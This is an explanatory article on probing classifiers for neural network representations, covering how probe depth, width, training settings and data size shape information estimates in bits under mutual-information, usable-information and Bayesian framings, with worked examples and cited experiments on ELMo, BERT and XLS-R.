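# How probe hyperparameters affect estimates of the information in neural network representations

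## What a probe-based information estimate is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to find out what that activity reveals about some property of the network's input. Researchers often use a single subtraction to convert the probe's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, into a number of bits, which they report as the information the activity carries about the property. This number depends on how they built and trained the probe as well as on the network.

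### Representations and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights the network learned during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a trained network's layer produces for a given input is a *representation*. When a language model processes the sentence "love is blind", each layer produces a representation for each word, typically several hundred or several thousand numbers long. These numbers are unlabeled, and a person can't tell by looking at them whether "love" is a noun or a verb here.

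A probe is a classifier used to find out what information a network's representations contain. For example, a researcher takes sentences in which annotators have marked every word's part of speech, runs them through the network, saves the representations, and trains the probe to predict the mark (the *label*) from those representations alone. The network is *frozen*, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the probe's weights change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, and made sure that the measurement never altered the network. According to *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in code, researchers who probe a large language model typically place a probe after each layer, and have used such probes to study hallucinations and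 reduce sycophancy. Belinkov cautions in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows a correlation between representation and label, but the network may not use that information to produce its output.

The probe assigns a probability to every possible label, and training adjusts its weights step by step to raise the probability of the correct one. A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore test it on *held-out data*, labelled examples not used in training, and often reserve a further portion, the validation set, for choosing between probes.

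### The settings of a probe

A probe's *hyperparameters* are the settings that the researcher chooses before training finds its weights. Several of them concern architecture. The simplest probe is linear. For each label, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and adds a constant, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers between the representation and this computation. *Depth* is the number of layers, *width* is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the *activation function* is the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

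Other hyperparameters govern training. The *learning rate* scales each adjustment to the weights, and the *batch size* is the number of examples the probe processes between adjustments. An *epoch* is one pass through the training set, so with 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50 it takes 20 adjustments. *Weight decay* pulls the weights towards zero. *Dropout* switches off a random share of the inputs or hidden units at each step. *Early stopping* ends training before the training loss has stopped falling, usually when the validation loss starts to rise. The last three are forms of regularisation, which means they make the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training set.

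A *configuration* is one complete choice of these settings. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used hidden layers of 1,000 units by default, with no dropout or weight decay. They halved the learning rate after each epoch that failed to improve the validation loss, and stopped training after four such epochs in a row. These are ordinary choices, but the question of how well a network represents parts of speech doesn't require 1,000 units rather than 50.

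### From loss to bits

The *entropy* of a label measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the representation. For a label $Y$ that takes each value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A balanced binary label, like a fair coin flip, has an entropy of 1 bit, while a binary label that takes one of its values 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits because it is easier to predict. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory*, learning the suit of a card from a shuffled deck gives 2 bits of information, and learning exactly which of the 52 cards it is gives about 5.7 bits.

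Now let $R$ be the representation. The *conditional entropy* $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows $R$, and *mutual information* is the difference that knowing $R$ makes:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

This is the reduction in uncertainty that an ideal, unlimited predictor would get from the representation. Such a predictor would know $p(y \mid r)$, the true probability of every label given every possible vector, and nobody has that knowledge. The probe supplies a substitute, $q(y \mid r)$. Its *held-out cross-entropy*, $\mathrm{CE}(q)$, is the average of $-\log_2 q(y \mid r)$ over held-out examples, or the average number of bits it takes to encode the true label using the probe's probabilities. (Software often works with natural logarithms and gives the answer in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits, as McAllester (2023), in *Some Information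 Theory*, notes.) The *information estimate* puts this cross-entropy where the conditional entropy should be:

$$\hat{I} = H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}(q).$$

Suppose the label is binary and balanced, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the probe's held-out cross-entropy is 0.4 bits. A probe that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.76 would have about this cross-entropy. The information estimate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits.

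In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues probed a multilingual version of the language model BERT for parts of speech. For English, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept the one with the best validation loss, which had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on the test data. The labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, so the estimate was 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits.

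### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The substitution of $q$ for $p$ has a cost, and Pimentel and colleagues show which way it pushes the answer. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the true distribution of representations and labels:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(Y \mid R)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid R)}{q(Y \mid R)}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{CE}(q) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

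$$H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}(q) = I(R;Y) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;\le\; I(R;Y)$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the label using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The mutual information in the worked example is therefore at least 0.6 bits. It is at most 1 bit, because the label has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

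The bound holds only in expectation, so an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true information. On a small held-out set, a probe's cross-entropy can fall below its expected value by chance, and the label entropy is itself estimated from label frequencies in a corpus. The bound does not hold on the training data, because a probe that has memorised its examples can reach a cross-entropy near zero even if the representations contain no information about the label beyond those examples.

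Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the same identity to show that cross-entropy equals label entropy, minus mutual information, plus the divergence. A low loss can therefore mean that the representation contains a lot of information about the label, or that the probe's predictions are close to the true probabilities, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

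The divergence can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Pimentel and colleagues also probed fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. Under a mild assumption, BERT's representation of a word determines which word it is, so it must have at least as much mutual information with the part of speech as the fastText vector. In Basque, however, the estimates were 2.81 bits for BERT and 2.88 for fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

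### Usable information

Mutual information is awkward for comparing a network's layers. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with something else, so a later layer can never have more of it than the layer that feeds it. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, almost always did better at deeper layers, with validation error falling from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. The network could not have added information about the classes, so the probes improved because it made the classes easier to extract.

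Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build ease of extraction into the definition. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in cipher. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader with ordinary means learns next to nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, and define *usable information*, or V-information, as the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor in the family can achieve:

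$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right].$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true label given $R$, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest average loss the family can achieve. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without access to the representation. For ordinary probes, which can ignore their input and output any fixed set of probabilities, it equals the label entropy. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family of ordinary probes, usable information is at most the mutual information, and computation on the representation can increase it, as decryption does.

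Mutual information and usable information can differ greatly. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of assigning each sentence a unique, arbitrary serial number. The serial number has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does, but it is clearly less useful. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation may have high mutual information with a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

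Hewitt and colleagues also explain how probing estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. Choosing a type of probe fixes the family, training searches the family for its best member, and the held-out cross-entropy is the estimate. The same subtraction therefore estimates usable information and gives a lower bound on mutual information, and researchers disagree about which of the two a probe should estimate.

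### Control tasks, accuracy and bits

A probe can use memorisation to score well even on held-out data, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set. If the probe has learned to recognise individual words, it can predict the usual part of speech of each. Hewitt and Liang designed the *control task* to measure a probe's capacity to memorise in this way. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn the task only by memorising which tag goes with each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored almost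 the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

Selectivity in this form uses accuracy, the share of examples for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. Accuracy can be high even when the information estimate is zero bits. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model predicts "no snow" every day for a subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. The model is right 99.93% of the time but has no predictive power. A probe that always gave the base rate of snow would have the same accuracy and an information estimate of zero.

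The estimate also depends on the probe's confidence, because cross-entropy depends on the probability given to the true label, while accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Consider two probes for a balanced binary label, each correct on 90% of held-out examples. If one always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the estimate is 0.53 bits. If the other always gives 0.999, each mistake has a loss of almost ten bits, and the estimate drops to about 0.002 bits. Slightly more confidence would make the estimate negative, although mutual information and usable information cannot be negative.

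The two measures also rank probe configurations differently in practice. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes in more than 10,000 configurations and computed the gap between the real task and the control task in both accuracy and cross-entropy. The rank correlation between the two gaps was 0.13 for English and 0.06 for both French and Spanish, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. With correlations this low, a configuration's rank on one measure is a poor guide to its rank on the other, although Zhu and Rudzicz treat these figures as strong baselines for agreement.

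*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) identifies the common scale of bits as the main strength of usable information, but the scale does not determine what a particular figure refers to. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt considers the objection that a network would seem to know more whenever someone finds a better way of extracting its knowledge. Hewitt replies that one can either accept that the amount depends on who is extracting it or treat every result as a lower bound on the information present. The same problem arises when a researcher trains a grid of probes on one layer of one network with one set of labels. If two configurations give 0.6 and 0.8 bits on the same representation, the researcher still has to decide what each figure measures.

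## How the probe's settings enter the estimate

Suppose the estimate of 0.6 bits came from a linear probe and the estimate of 0.8 bits from an MLP, with both probes trained on the same representations and tested on the same held-out examples. The mutual information between representation and label doesn't depend on the probe, so the difference of 0.2 bits must come from the probes or from chance. A probe's settings can affect the estimate only by changing how much it differs from the true mutual information.

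### Splitting the error

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of all probes with a given architecture, one for every possible choice of weights. Training picks out one member of the family, $q$. Write $\mathrm{CE}(q)$ for its expected cross-entropy on new data and $\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}(q)$ for its average on one particular test set. Likewise, $\hat{H}(Y)$ is the label entropy computed from the label frequencies in a corpus. The information estimate $\hat{I}$ then differs from the mutual information by three terms:

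$$I(R;Y) - \hat{I} = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R)}_{\text{family gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)}_{\text{learning gap}} + \underbrace{\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}(q) - \mathrm{CE}(q)\big] - \big[\hat{H}(Y) - H(Y)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The *family gap* arises because even the best probe of a given architecture may not match the ideal predictor. It can't be negative, since no predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy than one that knows the true probabilities. The *learning gap* arises because limited data and imperfect optimisation keep training from reaching that best probe. It can't be negative either, since $q$ belongs to the family and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest expected loss in the family. Both gaps can therefore only lower the expected estimate, while sampling error can raise or lower the estimate from any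 one sample.

The linear probe and the MLP share their test labels, so any error in the label entropy cancels in the comparison. If the test set is large enough to make the remaining noise small, the MLP's estimate is 0.2 bits higher because it missed 0.2 bits less of the information in the representation, which is the same for both probes. The exception is when a researcher tries many configurations and reports the best test score, which partly selects for luck and pushes the estimate up.

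The noise depends mostly on the size of the test set. Pimentel and colleagues had 412 test words for Marathi and 24,958 for English. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits from word to word, the standard error of the average is about 0.07 bits for Marathi and under 0.01 bits for English. The label entropy is a smaller source of error. Computing it from observed frequencies underestimates it on average, by roughly $(K-1)/2N$ nats for $K$ labels and $N$ independent examples. With the 15 Marathi tags and 2,997 training words, this comes to about 0.003 bits.

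In computer vision, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, made a similar split for linear probes on image encoders. They estimated the best achievable error from the probe's error on its own training images, and attributed the extra error on images withheld from the probe to finite data. Among the 169 encoders they analysed, this extra error is the largest source of error in recent models, whereas the main problem in early ones was that a linear probe could not extract the information.

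The size of the learning gap also depends on the representation. With all of the labelled training images, a probe on the SwAV encoder scored 76% and a probe on the MSN encoder scored 74%. With three labelled images per class, probes on the same encoders scored 37% and 63%, respectively.

The comparison of training and test loss also works in bits. If training finds the family's lowest possible loss on the training set, that loss is on average no higher than $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$, because the weights fit those particular examples. The expected held-out loss is no lower than $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. Held-out loss minus training loss is therefore, on average, an upper bound on the learning gap. The bound is too high to be useful for a wide MLP that memorises its training set, and it doesn't hold for a probe that stopped early.

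### Which setting affects which gap

Depth, width and the activation function determine which functions a probe can compute, so they set the family gap. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family never raises its conditional entropy. Adding units to a hidden layer enlarges the family, because setting the extra units' outgoing weights to zero recovers the narrower probe. Adding a layer also enlarges it, provided the layer is wide enough to pass its input on unchanged. Replacing ReLU with another activation function produces a different family, and the gap can grow or shrink.

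Architecture also affects the learning gap, because a larger family is harder to search with the same data. Xu and colleagues bound the error from estimating usable information on a finite sample. Their bound has one term for the complexity of the family and another for chance variation. Both typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving them takes four times the data. Such bounds are loose. For linear predictors of a continuous quantity, with inputs, outputs and weights all of length at most 1, the bound is still about 0.35 nats (0.5 bits) with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. Theory therefore does not settle whether a wider probe will give a higher estimate. Widening the probe can only shrink the family gap or leave it unchanged, but it may increase the learning gap, and the result depends on which changes more.

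The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs affect the learning gap because they influence which member of the family training reaches, without changing the family itself. The amount of training data also affects the learning gap, while the amount of test data affects only sampling error. Dropout and early stopping can shrink the learning gap by preventing the probe from fitting chance patterns, or widen it by keeping the probe away from its best weights.

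Weight decay is harder to classify. A strict limit on the size of the weights, as in the example from Xu and colleagues, defines a smaller family. Weight decay is a softer version of this restriction that discourages large weights during training but still allows them. The shortfall it causes can be counted under either heading without changing the total.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

Suppose the representation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the sign of their product, which is positive when the coordinates agree and negative when they differ. This is exclusive-or in a different notation. The label has 1 bit of entropy and the representation determines it completely, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

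A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and gives the positive label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ when the label is positive and $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ when it is negative. The two positive cases have scores $c + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $c - (w_1 + w_2)$, which average to $c$. The two negative cases have scores $c \pm (w_1 - w_2)$, which also average to $c$. Both loss functions curve upwards, so the average loss over a pair of scores is at least the loss at the average score:

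$$\mathrm{CE} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{-c}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{c}) \;\ge\; 1.$$

The best the linear probe can do is set all its weights to zero and give both labels a probability of one half every time. The estimate is 0 bits, and no amount of data or training will improve it. (A linear rule can still classify three of the four cases correctly, by answering "positive" only when both coordinates are +1. Accuracy of 75% is therefore within reach of a family whose usable information is zero.)

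Adding a hidden layer with two ReLU units lets the probe compute $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$. Their sum $s$ is 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they differ. If the output score is $k(s-1)$, it equals $+k$ for every positive case and $-k$ for every negative one, so the loss is always $\log_2(1+e^{-k})$. At $k = 5$, the loss is 0.01 bits and the estimate is 0.99 bits. As $k$ grows, the estimate approaches 1 bit.

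The value of $k$ depends on training. If early stopping or weight decay leaves $k$ at 1, the loss is 0.45 bits and the estimate is 0.55 bits, even though the probe classifies every example correctly. The missing 0.45 bits are entirely due to the learning gap. The linear probe misses 1 bit on the same four points, entirely because of the family gap.

### Mutual information as the target

Researchers disagree about whether the linear probe's estimate of 0 bits is a mistake. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the natural measure of how much information a representation contains about a label is the mutual information between them. On this view, 0 bits is a valid but useless lower bound. Every hyperparameter is a nuisance, and the researcher should use the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because it has the smallest total gap.

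This contradicts the common advice to prefer simple probes. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a highly accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no difference between the two, because a probe can learn to predict new labels from a representation only if the representation carries information about them.

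Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, likewise treat probe capacity as affecting the quality of an estimate but not the quantity being estimated, so a worse estimate is always a lower one. When linear-probe estimates rise from layer to layer, Choi et al. conclude only that the probe misses less of the information at later layers.

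They also prove that if a linear probe perfectly separates balanced binary labels with a margin of $d$, the error in the estimate is less than $e^{-d}$. But they measure the margin on the scale of the probe's score, so doubling the weights doubles the margin. If nothing limits the weights, the margin can be arbitrarily large, as with $k$ in the exclusive-or example. The bound is therefore informative about the representation only when something, such as weight decay or a short training run, keeps the weights small.

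The argument for using the best-performing probe is sound for a single representation. It is weaker for comparing two, because the best available probe for each may miss a different amount of information. This is how BERT's estimate fell below fastText's in Basque. Pimentel and colleagues also found a lower estimate for BERT than for fastText in five more of their eleven languages, even though every estimate came from the best of 50 probes.

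### Usable information as the target

Usable information includes the family gap in its definition instead of counting it as error. By this definition, 0 bits is the correct answer for a linear probe in the exclusive-or example, because a linear predictor can't use the information the representation contains. If the network computed the product $ab$ and added it as a third coordinate, linear usable information would rise from 0 bits to 1, but mutual information wouldn't change.

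The architecture then helps define the quantity being estimated. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form of the relationship between representation and label, and say the reasons for it should come from outside the theory. They deliberately don't say which family is correct. Choosing whichever family gives the highest figure would defeat the purpose. The learning gap is still an error, since training only approximates the best member of the family. A researcher should therefore keep the best-performing learning rate for a given architecture, but has no reason to prefer an MLP's 0.8 bits to a linear probe's 0.6, because the two figures estimate different quantities.

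An estimate that depends on the researcher's choice of probe family seems arbitrary. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, raise this objection to studies that look only for linearly encoded information, and propose placing the restriction elsewhere.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell make the amount of training data part of the definition. They model the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over a model's weights and updates it after seeing a set $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The agent makes one prediction of the label that uses the representation and another that doesn't. *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference in their losses:

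$$I_{\theta}(R \to Y \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_{\theta}(Y \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_{\theta}(Y \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N).$$

Each $H_{\theta}$ is the agent's expected cross-entropy on new data. In the experiments, an agent with no data ignores the representation, so the value starts at zero. As $N$ grows, the value converges under standard conditions to the mutual information if the agent's family contains the true distribution, and to usable information if it does not.

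Between these extremes, Bayesian mutual information can be negative, unlike mutual information. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, two variables are independent, but the agent's prior favours equal values. With two classes, the agent gives the matching value a probability of 2/3, is right half the time, and has an average loss of 1.085 bits. Without the second variable, its loss would have been 1 bit, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits.

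Processing data can also increase the information an agent can extract from it. Suppose the label depends on how far a count lies above or below its mean, and the agent doesn't know the mean. Subtracting the mean in advance saves the agent from having to learn it.

The agent also has to learn the baseline, $H_{\theta}(Y \mid \mathbf{d}_N)$, and a poor baseline would inflate the difference. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information never exceeds the true mutual information if the baseline is at least as close to the true label frequencies as the average of the predictions the agent makes from the representation. They expect simple smoothed label counts to meet this condition when the number of labels is small.

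Pimentel and Cotterell ran experiments in four languages with 50 data sizes, from a single example to a full treebank (a corpus with grammatical annotations). One task was to label the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. With few English examples, the values for BERT and two related models were negative, while the value for fastText was positive. They attribute this to overfitting, which happens easily with high-dimensional representations and a weak prior. On English parts of speech, fixed random vectors for each word slowly approached fastText's values as the data grew, as the theory predicts, because both kinds of vector identify only the word.

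In practice they did not average over all plausible weights. They used gradient descent with weight decay to find the single most probable set, because weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The number they report is therefore close to an ordinary information estimate at a stated $N$, and a badly chosen learning rate can still spoil it. What changes is the status of the settings:

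| Setting | Mutual information | Usable information | Bayesian mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, width, activation function | Nuisance | Part of the quantity | Part of the quantity |
| Learning rate, batch size, epochs | Nuisance | Nuisance | Nuisance |
| Weight decay | Nuisance | Nuisance, unless it defines the family | Part of the quantity, as the prior |
| Amount of training data | Nuisance | Nuisance | Part of the quantity |

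### What an ideal probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues themselves supply the most serious argument against mutual information as a target. Let $S$ be a sentence and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the sequence of representations that BERT computes from it. By the data processing inequality, the representations can't have more mutual information with the label than the sentence has. Now assume that every representation is unique, so that no two sentences, and no two positions, ever produce the same vector. Some function then recovers the sentence from the representations, and applying the inequality to that function gives the reverse result:

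$$I(Y;S) \;\ge\; I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(Y;S).$$

The two quantities must be equal. An ideal probe would measure how much information the sentence contains about the label, which depends on the language and the annotation scheme. The result would be the same for any other network with unique representations, including a useless one. Comparing BERT with word-level vectors has the same problem, because an ideal probe would then measure how much information about the label the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is also a property of language.

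This is hard to reconcile with the advice to use the best probe available. If every network has the same mutual information with the label, then networks differ only in the family gap and the learning gap, which better probes remove.

### Are representations unique?

The argument depends on the uniqueness assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues called mild and did not test. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For any two prompts, the difference between their last-token representations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have no chance of landing in. The paper rules out the first possibility by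 constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations. With random initial weights, all prompts therefore have different last-token representations with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

The theorem covers random initial weights, which strengthens the objection. A last-token representation has exactly as much mutual information with a label before training as after it.

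Nikolaou and colleagues also made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. Their algorithm, which recovers a prompt from all the representations in a layer, reconstructed every token correctly in GPT-2 Small.

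The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. For decoder-only models, the assumption as Pimentel and colleagues state it is false, because a token's representation depends only on the text up to that point. The word "love" has the same representation at the start of "love is blind", where it is a noun, and "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. The objection still holds if we replace the whole sentence with the text so far. An ideal probe would then measure how much that text tells us about the part of speech, which is still a fact about language.

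The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested the effect of rounding the representations. There were no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. As von Strauss points out, the sample of 100,000 texts is a tiny part of all possible prompts. Still, the evidence favours uniqueness for last-token representations at the precision researchers normally use for probing.

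### The reply from ease of extraction

Uniqueness is a weak property, since two vectors 0.001 apart count as distinct even though a probe trained on a few thousand examples may be unable to use the difference. Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument, but they see BERT as doing useful work on a sentence, much as decryption does on a coded message. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

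Pimentel and colleagues had already acknowledged this interpretation, and their paper ends by recommending that the field pursue ease of extraction. Their difficulty was measuring it. They note that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs if it has enough units.

The same fact limits what usable information can measure. As the permitted width grows, the family gap shrinks towards zero, usable information rises to the mutual information, and the data-processing objection applies again. Usable information can therefore depend on the network only if the probe family excludes some functions.

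A similar problem has appeared in causal abstraction, where researchers alter a network's representations and check whether its behaviour changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They use an alignment map to translate between the representations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps reached near-perfect alignment even for networks that could not perform the task. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained network.

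Researchers still disagree about whether to restrict the form of the predictor or the data. Hewitt and colleagues restrict the predictor and say that usable information does not measure how many examples it takes to learn. Two representations could therefore have equal linear usable information even if one needs a hundred examples and the other a hundred thousand. Pimentel and Cotterell restrict the data, which captures this difference, but their estimate also depends on the probe's architecture and prior. Under either approach, a result such as "0.8 bits" is incomplete without the probe's architecture, and under Pimentel and Cotterell's it also needs the weight decay and the number of training examples.

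## Depth, width and activation function

Whether a larger probe gives a higher estimate is an open question in theory, so the effect of architecture has to be measured by experiment. The effect depends on the label being predicted. Linear probes and MLPs predict a word's part of speech equally well, but MLPs are several points better at predicting which word depends on which. Most of these experiments measure accuracy or a ranking score rather than information in bits.

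### Width and depth on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 2 to 1,000 units on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe has no hidden layer to narrow, so they limited its *rank* by splitting its weight matrix into two smaller ones. The first reduces the representation to, say, 10 numbers, and the second computes the scores of all 45 tags from those.

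They also probed for dependency edges, where the probe has to pick out the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "love is blind", for example, "love" depends on "blind". The simplest probe for pairs of words is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the numbers in one representation by the numbers in the other and takes a weighted sum of the products. The control task for dependency edges gives each distinct word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results are accuracies in per cent:

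| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Dependency edge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | – | – |
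| Two hidden layers, 50 units | – | – | 92.8 | 89.8 |

When a probe predicts parts of speech, widening its single hidden layer from 10 units to 1,000 adds 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. The extra units mostly help the probe memorise words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of units are larger than necessary for this task.

The number of weights poorly predicts how much a probe can memorise. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the full linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the 10-unit MLP has about 10,700. The MLP still scores nine points higher on the control task.

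For dependency edges, by contrast, one hidden layer improves on the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, and a second adds another 1.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. But part of the difference comes from training, because adding weight decay raised the bilinear probe's score from 89.0% to 91.0%. That leaves it 1.3 points behind the MLP with one hidden layer, so the type of probe probably matters less than the first comparison suggests.

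Probes with nearly equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs to predict parts of speech and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but worse at names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combines two clues, the plural ending and the word's status as a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

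None of these figures is in bits. Choi and colleagues derive the loose limits that accuracy puts on the information estimate. When a probe gives the wrong answer, the true label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 1 bit. A probe with 97.2% accuracy therefore has a cross-entropy of at least 0.028 bits. When a probe correctly picks one of 45 tags, that tag's probability can be only slightly above 1/45, for a loss of almost 5.5 bits. Real probes rarely give correct answers such low probabilities, but the table can't show whether the 10-unit and 1,000-unit probes would give the same estimate.

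### Information estimates from a speech model

Choi and colleagues computed information estimates for probes of different sizes. They probed XLS-R, a multilingual speech model with 24 transformer layers and 300 million weights, using recordings in six languages. The labels were 76 words and 99 phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). They cut out the audio for each word or phoneme, ran it through the model and averaged the representations over time.

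For words, they compared three probes at layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 23. The first was linear and the second was an MLP with 1,000 ReLU units. For the third, they froze XLS-R up to the layer in question and trained everything above it to predict the label. The linear probe gave the lowest estimates and the third probe gave the highest, with the MLP in between, as one would expect if larger probes miss less of the information.

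However, this comparison doesn't isolate capacity. The third probe includes nearly the whole network at layer 0 but almost none of it at layer 23, and its estimate drops steeply near the top of the network, where the probe becomes small. The probe also starts from XLS-R's pretrained weights. A randomly initialised network of the same shape might have a much larger learning gap and a lower estimate.

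The shape of the layer-by-layer curve also depended on the probe and the label. Linear estimates for words peaked in the middle layers, while those for phonemes never fell from one layer to the next. Choi and colleagues then changed the minimum number of recordings a word needed for inclusion. A higher minimum left fewer words to tell apart, which made the task easier, and the peak in the linear curve gradually disappeared. When they trained the rest of the network, the estimate as a share of the label entropy stayed about the same. A linear curve can therefore peak in the middle layers because the task is hard for a linear probe, even if those layers hold no more information.

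In the early layers, training the rest of the network gave slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher information estimate in bits.

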